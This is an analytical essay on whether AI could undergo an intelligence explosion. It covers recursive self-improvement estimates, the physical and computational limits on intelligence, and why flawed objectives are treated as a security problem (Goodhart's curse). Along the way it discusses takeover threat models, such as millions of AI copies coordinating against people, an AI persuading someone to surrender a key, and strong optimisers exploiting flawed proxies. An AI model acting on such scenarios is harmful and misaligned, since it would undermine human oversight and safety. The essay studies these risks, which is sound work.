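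- It can calculate its updates more accurately, but only until they are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can change its prior, but it has no intelligent way to do this without data.
- It can get better data, but for this it has to deal with the outside world.

A system that only rewrites its own software will hit a limit. In a comment that Brundage quotes, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that the complexity of problems may grow exponentially, which would be another limit. This could also explain why whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours without being superintelligent.

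Neither argument establishes where the limit is, which is a weakness because a limit far above humanity's combined abilities would be no obstacle to premise 1. Software has had a lot of room to improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 in seven years. People made most of those improvements, so this doesn't show that AI could have made them by itself, but it does suggest that the first systems were nowhere near Benthall's limits. Benthall says his argument is not decisive, and it covers only a system that gets no new hardware or data, while AI companies buy both.

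The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader version of the first objection, that good ideas get harder to find. History supports this. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has needed ever more research effort. The reply is that AI could supply that effort. Rising difficulty rules out an explosion only if it outpaces the growth in effort, and in the older industries the researchers were people, whose numbers could grow only slowly.

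The reading group raised a different objection. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 6* sets out Bostrom's reasoning in ten steps and picks out the fifth as the most controversial. The fifth step is that high effort and low recalcitrance before the crossover will either produce explosive growth or mean that the crossover is close. Grace thought it was quite a leap from "effort will rise" to a project that rivals the whole world as a source of its own improvements.

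Her example was Google. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, its own staff might spend only 0.5% of their working time searching, so they would save 0.05% of their time. The next improvement would then come 1.0005 times as fast, and Google would need about 1,400 such improvements to double its speed. The feedback becomes noticeable only when a company's product does a large share of the company's own work.

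Grace also questioned whether extra effort speeds up progress much. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply after the 1979 oil crisis, but some measures of progress in the technology continued in nearly a straight line. Brundage describes this as surprisingly little evidence that funding and progress are strongly related. That is fair, but it was one example, which Grace presented as a start. It also concerns funding, which may take years to produce trained researchers, whereas a company can put a better AI system to work immediately.

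Her remaining doubt was whether a new human-level system would find easy gains to make, such as by learning from all the text on the internet. It would probably have used these up on its way to human level. Current practice supports this, since developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text from the beginning.

### Growing in numbers

All of these arguments are about AI becoming more intelligent. In a 2022 Cold Takes post, Holden Karnofsky focused instead on the number of AIs, and estimated how many copies of a human-level system there might be.

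He imagined a system, arriving around 2036, that can do anything a person working remotely can do. He assumed that training it takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running it takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. So its owner could use the same amount of computing that trained the system to run about 300 million copies for a year each.

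That would be over 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. That number may understate how much work they could do, because copies don't sleep. If they ran nonstop, they would work as many hours as about 1.3 billion people with 40-hour weeks. They could also earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run on less computing power.

The result depends on training the system taking vastly more computing than running it. If running it took ten times as much computing, there would be 30 million copies instead. Karnofsky's figure for running the system was only a tenth of the central estimate in Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which he relied on. But he also chose a low-end figure for training, and he says that central estimates for both would give even more copies.

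Nobody outside the companies can redo this calculation properly for 2026. Cunningham and colleagues found little data on how much computing has gone into training since 2024, and none on what companies spend on running AI for their own research. But the number of copies scales with the computing used for training, so a system that took a thousandth as much to train, and the same amount to run, would give about 300,000 copies.

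That is close to a forecast in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), from the American think tank FAI, that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory would grow from thousands to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands. A workforce of that size would be tiny compared with humanity, but far larger than any safety team that had to check its work.

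A head count may also be misleading. The earlier evidence suggested that groups do well partly because different people make different mistakes. Copies of one system will tend to make the same mistakes, so 300 million of them are probably worth less than 300 million different people for checking each other's work. The copies might coordinate better, since they would have much in common.

Karnofsky's argument largely avoids the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because it doesn't need one project to pull ahead. The copies could belong to thousands of competing owners. He responds to the idea of a "balance of power" between these owners by saying that if the AIs coordinate against people, what matters is the AIs' total number and resources compared with humans'. But the post assumes that they do coordinate, and leaves the reasons for later. Without that assumption, 300 million copies working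 for different owners would look a lot like the economy of trading and copying that Hanson described.

### The feedback loop in 2025 and 2026

In 2008 people often pictured recursive self-improvement as one program rewriting its own code. By 2026 the phrase usually meant a more gradual process in which AI systems work alongside an AI company's staff. According to a METR note (2026), some people apply the phrase to any feedback from a model's abilities to its improvement, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people.

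There was some feedback by then. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before an early version of its coding agent came out. Merged code per engineer rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic also compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. By April 2026, a new Claude model did better than the researchers in 64% of cases, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

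At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 by late August, according to a company chart reproduced by Willison (2026). Over 250 working days, that would come to $150,000 a year. Willison guessed that the steep rise at the end came from researchers getting early access to a new model.

These figures are very different from Grace's 0.05%. But lines of code and dollars measure how much AI the companies use, not how much faster AI improves as a result.

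Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would reach "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that it keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computing power. This is a stricter standard than Bostrom's exponential growth. With constant recalcitrance, a system grows by the same percentage each year, which is exactly on the borderline of self-sustaining acceleration.

The feedback loop has three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. The strength of each link is the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. If the product of the three strengths is above 1, progress accelerates by itself.

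They could estimate two of the links. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each roughly tripled every year, so the strength of the link between them is about 1. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to that score.

The remaining factor is the effect of capability on research. If seven more points are enough to triple research effort, each tripling in efficiency provides the effort needed for the next one. This requires each point to increase research effort by about 15%.

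The best available figures fall short of 15% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later said in a survey that AI made them about four times as productive. That gain, spread over 16 points, is 9% a point. To reach 15%, staff would have had to report a speed-up of about eleven times.

The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as the paper says. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point. The comparison also mixes models, because the staff were describing Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. Making engineers faster also raises research output proportionally less, because research needs computing power for experiments too.

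The threshold is just as uncertain. The same paper mentions another estimate, in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year once every stage of development is counted. With that number and no other changes, the threshold would drop from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% would be above it. On the other hand, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort has been growing faster than the paper assumes, each unit of it has achieved less, and the threshold should be higher.

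The calculation gives fairly weak evidence that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, and almost none about how soon it might. In METR's note, two of the researchers call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They also expect the effect of each extra point to grow. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

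Forecasts varied widely too. In August 2025, before most of this evidence appeared, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more hardware, would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. That is a different event, because an AI could build its successor without progress speeding up.

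### Bottlenecks and shared gains

Even a real acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. If AI cut the computing for that process to a hundredth, the total would fall only from 100 units to 50.5, and further work on the same process could save at most another 0.5. Cunningham and colleagues call such a short-lived acceleration a "growth spurt", and think it quite likely because AI will probably help more with some parts of training than with others. It should help most where results are easy to check, such as whether a program runs faster.

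Because of the same unevenness, an AI system might outgrow the rest of the world only in a narrow field. It could become superb at improving algorithms, and so keep the loop going, while making little progress at running a company or negotiating a treaty. According to the paper, such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, but a narrow system might discover something that made it broadly capable, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples.

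AI could also take off even if no single project does. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models several laboratories that learn from each other by reading each other's papers, reusing software and hiring from the same pool of people. Burtsev asks how much further improvement each improvement produces, after allowing for the work getting harder.

In a simple model with two AI laboratories, each extra point of improvement at one laboratory adds 0.7 points to its own next generation of AI and 0.4 points to the other's. Alone, each laboratory's gains would shrink towards zero, because 0.7 is less than 1. Together, the laboratories gain 1.1 points for every point gained in the previous generation, so their gains grow by 10% per generation. If a generation takes six months, the gains grow by 21% a year, and hiring more researchers can't speed this up much unless it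 also shortens the generation.

This supports Hanson's claim that growth comes from many parties copying each other, but it also means that copying could help to cause an explosion. It also counts against UberTool. Suppose that one of the two laboratories keeps its improvements secret while still copying the other's. The open laboratory gets nothing from outside, so its gains die out. The secretive one eventually runs out of things to copy, and its gains die out too. Yudkowsky's scenario needs a laboratory that gets more than one point back from its own work alone, which is roughly the condition that Anthropic does not yet meet on the figures from Cunningham and colleagues.

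## Limits set by physics and computation (from 2012)

Physics and mathematics limit what any AI system can do, however fast it improves. If those limits were close to what humanity already achieves, premise 1 would be false no matter how well AI laboratories reinvested their gains. In 2012 the computer scientist Drew McDermott used a limit from the theory of computation to argue against an intelligence explosion. Other critics have appealed to limits involving energy, chaos and how much a system can observe.

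### Energy per operation

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature (300 K), this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This is because, as Seth Lloyd explains in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the laws of physics never merge two different states of a closed system into one. Unless another part of the computer stores the information in an erased bit, it ends up in the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

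Lloyd also calculated that a computer with energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. If all the energy in one kilogram of matter (*E* = *mc*²) went into computing, the limit would be about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Lloyd warns that nobody may ever reach it. A later paper, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, argues that gravity lowers the limit by a factor of between a thousand and a billion, and that a more realistic computer, which uses atomic nuclei as its bits, could perform about 10³⁹ operations a second.

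Chips and brains are far from these limits. The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 700 watts. That is 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, or 240 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to do what a brain does. On that estimate, a brain running on about 20 watts uses about 7 million times the minimum per operation.

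These ratios slightly overstate what the limit allows, because an arithmetic operation normally erases more than one bit. Carlsmith calculates that an ideal computer with today's circuit designs could perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second on 20 watts, the power a brain uses, which is still 10,000 times his estimate for the brain. Even this isn't a firm ceiling, because Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in steps that erase nothing.

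### Eight billion brains in chips

Carlsmith got his estimate mainly by counting signals. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, with 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections between them. He thinks a typical neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, which would send 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals through those connections each second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations per signal gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

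As a check, he scaled up an image-recognition program from the small part of the brain that seems to do the same job to the whole brain. The middle version of this calculation gave 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, although he calls some of the inputs "very made-up". He compares the exercise to studying an old bridge before building a new one, because the old bridge can show how many bricks are enough but not the minimum needed.

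If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 8 billion brains perform 8 × 10²⁴, using 160 gigawatts. Matching that with H100s would take 8 billion chips and 5.6 terawatts, about one and a half times the average output of the world's power stations, which is a little under 4 terawatts. Chips also need cooling, networks and other equipment, which use power too. Business Today (2026) reports from Stanford University's AI Index that AI data centres were using about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, of which the chips used 11.8. With the same overheads, the 8 billion H100s would need about 14 terawatts.

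The world has far fewer chips than this. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were probably running. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) reports that the world is on pace for about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, which would be a fortieth of 8 billion.

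But the result depends heavily on the estimate for one brain:

| Operations a second to match one brain | H100s to match 8 billion brains | Power for the chips alone | Brains matched by all chips sold by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 80 million | 56 gigawatts | 2 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 8 billion | 5.6 terawatts | 20 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 800 billion | 560 terawatts | 200,000 |
| 10²¹ | 8 million billion | 5.6 million terawatts | 20 |

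Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that matching a brain takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. If it took that much, present hardware could not match all of humanity, because the chips would need about thirty times the power of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. At 10¹³ FLOP/s, existing chips could already match a quarter of humanity. Carlsmith finds the arguments for figures below his main range more convincing than those for figures above it.

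The number of chips was still growing quickly in 2026. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates, says the chips' total peak performance grew 2.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. At that rate, the 20 million would become 80 million in about a year and a half and 8 billion in a little over six years. Six more years of such growth seems unlikely, though. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's output, and thinks computing can't keep growing at recent rates unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

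Power is another obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* cites the International Energy Agency's estimate that data centres of all kinds have 120 gigawatts of capacity, with another 120 due by 2030. If AI used all 240 gigawatts, and chips drew the same share of it as in late 2025, there would be enough power for about 137 million H100s. Newer chips would do more with the same power, but they would have to be nearly 60 times as efficient as H100s to match humanity at the central estimate.

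Counting operations can also mislead. The Russian report adds that the chips' total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year, because newer chips have more memory and move data faster. That capacity is calculated, and in a test with a real model, one of the new chips reached only about half of its calculated figure. The calculation for brains also includes everything they do, such as seeing, walking and sleeping. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would each need only a tenth of the central estimate.

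Software matters even more. A chess program on a phone can beat every human player using a few watts, and 8 billion H100s would have no optimisation power without a useful program. Energy limits probably rule out replacing humanity brain for brain with the chips of 2026, unless the low estimates are right, but they don't rule out a system that gets better results from fewer operations.

### Whether brains are near the limit

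Jacob Cannell argues in a post on the forum LessWrong that the brain is already about as efficient as practical hardware can be. He thinks no device could beat the brain on speed, energy use or memory bandwidth without doing worse on one of the others. Gietelink Oldenziel calls Cannell's efficiency claim radical in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*.

Cannell's claim is about the practical limits on computation. A working computer has to erase bits reliably and send signals along wires, and both take much more energy than Landauer's minimum of *kT* ln 2. The 7-million-fold gap between the brain and that minimum therefore doesn't refute the claim.

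He thinks the brain's efficiency matters for the speed of an intelligence explosion. If the practical limit were a million times more efficient than the brain, hardware could improve a million-fold after matching the brain. That improvement might take two decades at recent rates, or much less with AI doing the research. If the brain is already near the limit, hardware would have little room to improve after matching it.

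Critics reply that this leaves software out. An AI system could improve by rewriting its own programs, without making its chips more efficient. Cannell says his post does not directly address how well the brain's learned methods suit important tasks. Software improvements would come from methods that suit those tasks better.

A more basic problem is that the size of a skull doesn't limit an AI system. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the body's metabolism limits the brain's power supply but not a computer's. A one-gigawatt data centre as energy-efficient as the brain could match 50 million brains. Matching all human brains would take 160 gigawatts, about 4% of the world's electricity.

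So if Cannell is right, and engineers reach the brain's efficiency, energy is hardly an obstacle to premise 1. On the central estimate, an H100 still uses 35 times as much power as a brain for the same work. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, cites a 2025 study by Pilz and colleagues which found that AI supercomputers become about 1.34 times as efficient each year. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 12 years.

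### Problems that grow too fast

Some problems get harder much faster than they get bigger. *P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*². *NP* is the class of problems for which a computer can *check* a proposed answer that quickly. For example, a computer can quickly check a finished school timetable for clashes, but finding a timetable without clashes may take a very long search. Most researchers believe, though nobody has proved, that P ≠ NP, which would mean that the hardest problems in NP have no fast general solution.

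The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that an intelligence explosion would follow if people built AI by an "extendible method", one that is easy to improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. In *Response to 'The Singularity' by David Chalmers*, McDermott (2012) argued that no such method exists if P ≠ NP. His definition of an extendible method required each new system to solve some of the hardest problems in NP quickly, up to a size that grew with every step.

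Muehlhauser and Salamon replied that an intelligence explosion doesn't need this, only a system that improves itself until it vastly outperforms people. Muehlhauser later wrote that McDermott agreed, though the reply did not resolve McDermott's other complaint, that Chalmers had not shown existing methods to be extendible enough.

The objection still makes a serious point, which is that extra computing power helps much less on some problems than on others. Suppose that a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps. At the central estimate of the brain's computing power, 8 billion brains could perform about 2.5 × 10³² steps in a year, enough to solve the problem up to size 107. A system with a million times as much computing power would reach size 127. If the problem took *n*² steps instead, the same system could solve it at sizes a thousand times larger than the brains could.

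In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen rejects almost every step of the argument that leads critics such as Ramez Naam to conclude from this that AI will change little. As Branwen summarises it, most tasks that matter are hard in this way, so the best system will solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. It will therefore earn only slightly more, and the difference won't add up to much in the long run.

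The proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers in the worst case, but people often don't need an exact answer or a method that works in every case. The travelling salesman problem, a standard example of a hard problem, asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they also had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Naam's own example was protein folding, which DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has since learned to predict for a huge number of natural proteins without needing a fast method for every conceivable protein.

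People can also avoid the hard problem. Breaking a good cipher may be impossible in practice, but Branwen lists many other ways the US National Security Agency gets at secrets, such as bugging computers while they are in the post, stealing keys and tapping cables.

Small advantages can also matter a lot. Branwen compares Magnus Carlsen, possibly the strongest human chess player ever, with Komodo, a leading program in 2016. Based on their ratings, Komodo would score about 94% in a single game. If every game ended in a win or a loss, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

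Turner gives a historical version of the reply. In 1940 it seemed possible that Hitler would win the war, and nobody would have dismissed the danger on the grounds that planning supply lines to North America involves NP-hard problems.

These replies defeat the claim that hard problems make AI harmless. But the travelling salesman example also shows how little some problems leave for AI to improve. Once a route is within 0.0474% of the shortest, a perfect planner could save less than one kilometre in every 2,000. The blogger reggieraye makes a similar point about planning and simulation in general in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*. An AI system may have better rules of thumb than people, but it cannot change how fast the problem grows.

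### No free lunch

Another objection uses a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, a note by Hovhannes Grigoryan, describes the theorem as showing that no optimisation algorithm outperforms any other when averaged over all problems. This might seem to imply that no AI system could be better than humanity at optimising in general.

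A small example shows why the theorem is true. Suppose each of three boxes either holds a prize or is empty, which makes eight possible arrangements. Any search that opens two boxes finds at least one prize in six of the eight, even if it uses the contents of the first box to choose the second. Those contents don't help because they give no information about the other boxes.

The real world is very different. If prizes usually come in neighbouring pairs, a search algorithm that has learned this pattern will beat one that has not. In lecture notes with the same title, Grigoryan (2026) says that people commonly misread "no algorithm is universally best" as "no better algorithm exists for my problem".

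The misreading would also rule out a large gap in ability between people and chimpanzees, because a person does no better than a chimpanzee when averaged over all conceivable problems. But MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) points out that there is a large cognitive gap between the two, and that it goes with a large gap in how well they can shape the world. The theorem has almost no bearing on premise 1, because the problems that matter for steering the world are clearly not a random sample of all problems.

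### Chaos

Chaos is a better objection. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast eventually becomes useless however good the forecaster is. If errors double every *d* days, a forecast lasts for

*d* × log₂ (largest acceptable error ÷ starting error)

days. Each doubling of precision therefore buys only *d* more days.

If errors in a weather model double every two days, and the forecast is useless once they reach 100 times their starting size, the forecast lasts about 13 days. Measurements a million times more precise would add 20 doublings, or 40 days. An AI system with those instruments could forecast the weather for nearly eight weeks, but it could not predict the weather on a particular day next year any better than anyone else. In the real atmosphere, the added precision would probably gain less time, because errors at small scales grow faster. Meteorologists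 often put the limit on forecasts at about two weeks.

More computing power doesn't always help either. Grigoryan's note describes "computational irreducibility", the physicist Stephen Wolfram's name for cases in which the only way to learn a system's future state is to simulate every step. A complexity theorist who posts as lazygraduatestudent partly disagrees with Branwen for similar reasons and thinks AI may never predict chaotic systems really well, but doesn't think this makes AI safe.

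Steering a system takes less prediction than it might seem to. Nobody can say where a broom balanced on its end will fall, but a juggler can keep it upright by watching it and moving a hand. Branwen quotes a remark usually attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, roughly that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones.

Turbulence is chaotic, but engineers can still control it to reduce drag. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) applies a theory of control to fluid flowing along a wall. The method uses sensor readings of the flow to counteract it at the wall. It doesn't need a long forecast, as long as the sensors keep supplying information.

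### What a bit of observation buys

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd worked out how much that information can help. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* they compare "open-loop" control, in which the controller acts blind, with "closed-loop" control, in which it observes the system first. They measure success by how many bits of uncertainty about the system's state the controller removes:

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*

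Here *I* is the mutual information between the controller and the state of the system before the controller acts. One bit of observation can therefore improve on the best blind control by at most one bit.

For example, a carriage is equally likely to be at any of eight stations on a circular line, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. A controller who cannot see the carriage can send it forward by any number of stations, but it will still be equally likely to be at any of the eight, so she removes none of the uncertainty. If a signal tells her which half of the line the carriage is on, she can move it four stations when it is in the far half and leave it alone otherwise. The carriage will then always be in the near half, which leaves 2 bits, so one bit of observation has removed one bit of uncertainty.

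*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) notes that similar work has found limits on how well living cells can control their own molecules, which depend on how many signalling events the cells use.

John Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can add. The answer can appear to violate the theorem. Suppose a dial has about a million positions (20 bits), and one of two levers sets it perfectly while the other does nothing. An engineer who has to guess which lever works removes 10 bits of uncertainty about the dial on average. If a lamp shows her which lever works, she removes all 20, so one bit of observation has added 10 bits of optimisation.

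The theorem still holds because, as *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* explains, its open-loop term is the best that blind control could achieve from *any* starting distribution, not just the actual one. If the left lever were certain to work, for example, an engineer could pull it blind and remove 20 bits. The limit with the lamp is therefore 21 bits, and she removes 20. So one well-chosen observation can let her remove far more than one extra bit.

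Guessing works poorly when many facts are missing. The engineer would pick the right lever half the time, but someone who needed 40 such facts would guess them all correctly about once in a trillion attempts. More thinking doesn't improve these odds if the facts are independent of everything the system has seen.

But people probably make poor use of what they have already recorded. Turner mentions an AI's ability to read thousands of books in seconds. A system that connected results from distant fields could find things in existing data that nobody has noticed. Once it had learned what it could from that data, it would need new observations, many of which would have to come from experiments in the real world.

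### Where people and AI share a ceiling

All these limits also apply to people, so an AI system could be far from all-powerful and still steer outcomes better than humanity does. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, argues this about P and NP. He says that robots would need only better rules of thumb than the ones people got from evolution to defeat humanity, even if they couldn't solve every hard problem quickly.

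The reply works wherever people are far below the limit, which probably includes most of science, engineering and politics. Nobody thinks today's medicines, for example, are within 0.0474% of the best possible. The reply also works for contests where a small edge decides the result, such as chess.

Premise 1 is false for targets where people already get close to the best possible result. A system that outperforms humanity at everything else will still only draw against a perfect player of noughts and crosses, and it cannot forecast the weather a year ahead much better than a good meteorologist can. But an AI system could often pursue the same end in another way, for example by storing grain instead of predicting the drought. The objection is strongest against scenarios in which a system thinks for a few days and then carries out a long plan without making further observations, because its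 early errors would grow and it could not correct them.

Limits that apply to both sides can also favour the defender. A cipher with a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys, and a system with a million times humanity's computing power would need vastly longer than the age of the universe to try them all. A quantum computer would need far fewer steps, but still about 10³⁸, so the system would have a better chance of getting the key by persuading someone to hand it over.

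People benefit in the same way when a solution is easier to check than to find. A clerk can check a timetable for clashes even if the system that produced it is far more capable than all of humanity. But if he doesn't know that the chemistry teacher can't work on Fridays, he will approve a timetable that has her teaching that day.

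## Why a flawed objective is treated as a security problem (from 2015)

In articles from 2015 to 2017, Yudkowsky argued that engineers' usual practice of ranking faults by how often they expect them to occur would fail for AI systems with flawed objectives. The practice usually makes sense because a fault that occurs once in a trillion uses may never affect anyone, but it fails when something is searching for the fault.

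He wrote MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) as a dialogue between a philanthropist and a computer security expert. The expert imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. Of about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, 10¹⁰⁰ make the program misbehave. At a billion random inputs a second, nobody would hit a bad one before the end of the universe. The bad inputs are a target of about 7,600 bits. But an attacker who understands the program can look for a weak part of the code and build a bad input piece by piece, much as a person can find a line of 22 letters in a few minutes with feedback on each letter.

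The philanthropist concludes that security is hard because the attacker may be cleverer than the programmer. The expert calls this almost right, but thinks the optimisation matters more than the attacker. The attacker's intelligence makes no difference if a program has no bad inputs, and anything that selects strongly for particular outcomes can push a program into states its designers never imagined.

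The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, also at MIRI, made the argument without an attacker in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018). The first example uses random numbers from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Only about one number in 32,000 exceeds 4, but the largest of a million almost always does.

Garrabrant's second example shows how small errors in the target matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Suppose you draw numbers evenly between 0 and 1 and keep the one furthest from 0.499. With ten numbers, you end up near 1 about 51% of the time. If you keep the number furthest from 0.501 instead, the chance drops to 49%. With 1,000 numbers, the same change lowers it from 93% to 7%, and with a million, from near certainty to almost zero. He concludes that under strong optimisation, even being roughly right requires something like a mathematician's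 precision. He doesn't ask for certainty that an AI system is safe, which he considers an impossibly high standard.

### Removing assumptions

Yudkowsky distinguishes what he calls ordinary paranoia from the *security mindset*, a term he takes from the security expert Bruce Schneier. An ordinarily paranoid programmer imagines attacks and blocks each one. To protect a file of passwords, she might hide it in a special part of the disk, encrypt it, and hide the key somewhere else. But the computer can still recover the passwords, and an attacker might trick it into doing that.

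Someone with the security mindset would ask whether the computer needs to store the passwords at all. It can instead store a *one-way hash* of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The computer can still check a password by hashing it, but a thief who reads the file can't use the hashes to log in. The safety of the passwords no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

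Yudkowsky applies this to AI too. He once discussed how to stop an AI system from improving too far while left unwatched overnight, and the other person thought such fast improvement unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that designers shouldn't have to guess, since the system could measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a set amount until a programmer approved the changes. More generally, he thinks designers should never run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded and then count on safeguards to make it fail.

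This approach slows development. According to the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a secure version of a new kind of system takes at least two years or 50% longer to build, whichever is less, and this is an optimistic estimate. The security expert also says that nobody can add robustness at the end. Whether AI designers should spend the extra time depends a lot on how often a strong search finds something harmful.

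### How much of a high score is real

Yudkowsky coined the name *Goodhart's curse* for a combination of Goodhart's law and the *optimiser's curse* from decision analysis. The optimiser's curse applies when you estimate the value of many options and choose the one with the highest estimate. That option will probably turn out worse than you estimated, even if your estimates are right on average, because the highest estimate is usually high partly by luck.

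The simplest case is:

proxy score = true value + error

Suppose the true value and the error are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. The standard deviation of the proxy score is then √2, or about 1.41. The highest of a million draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring candidate scores about 6.9. The true value and the error have the same variance, so on average each contributes half of this score, or about 3.4.

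| Candidates | Highest proxy score | True value of that candidate | Highest true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 8.6 | 4.3 | 6.1 |

The highest-scoring candidate out of a million has, on average, a true value of half its score, and it is probably not the best candidate. It is still far better than a random pick, whose true value would average 0, and a larger search does better still. If the error had three times the standard deviation of the true value, the chosen candidate's true value would average only a tenth of its score, but that would still be about 1.5.

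Noise alone lowers the return on optimisation without making it harmful. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* likewise argues that people who optimise get less than they expected because of the optimiser's curse, but are still better off on average than if they hadn't optimised.

That isn't always true, because some estimates are much noisier than others. Arbital's article on Goodhart's curse gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate will belong to one of the bad options about 90% of the time, so choosing it loses about $17 on average, whereas choosing at random loses $5. Someone who knew which estimates were noisy could discount them, but a mistake in the discounts would give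 the search another error to exploit.

Rare exceptions can also make optimisation harmful. Suppose that, in the simple model, one candidate in 100,000 is a disaster with a proxy score of 10. A search through 1,000 candidates has about a 1% chance of finding one. A search through a million will almost certainly find one, and will choose it because its score is higher than the 6.9 expected from the best of the other candidates. Heavy-tailed errors, which are extremely large more often than normally distributed errors, can also cancel the benefit of a stronger search.

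Even ordinary noise does harm if people pay according to the score. A company that pays for a candidate scored at 6.9 but gets one whose actual value is 3.4 may lose money, even though the candidate is good. Bidders at auctions have the same problem, because the winner is often someone who overestimated the item's value.

A flawed proxy cannot cause large losses, however strong the search, if its error is small for every available option. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) considers a proxy whose error is at most ε for every option. Choosing the option with the highest proxy score then loses at most 2ε compared with the best option. For example, if plans are rated out of 100 and no rating is more than 3 points off, a best plan with a true value of 90 is rated at least 87. The chosen plan is rated at least as highly, so its true value is at least 84.

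This guarantee holds only if the error is small for every option. Designers usually know only that it is small for the options they have tested, and a strong search may reach options very different from those. Arbital acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

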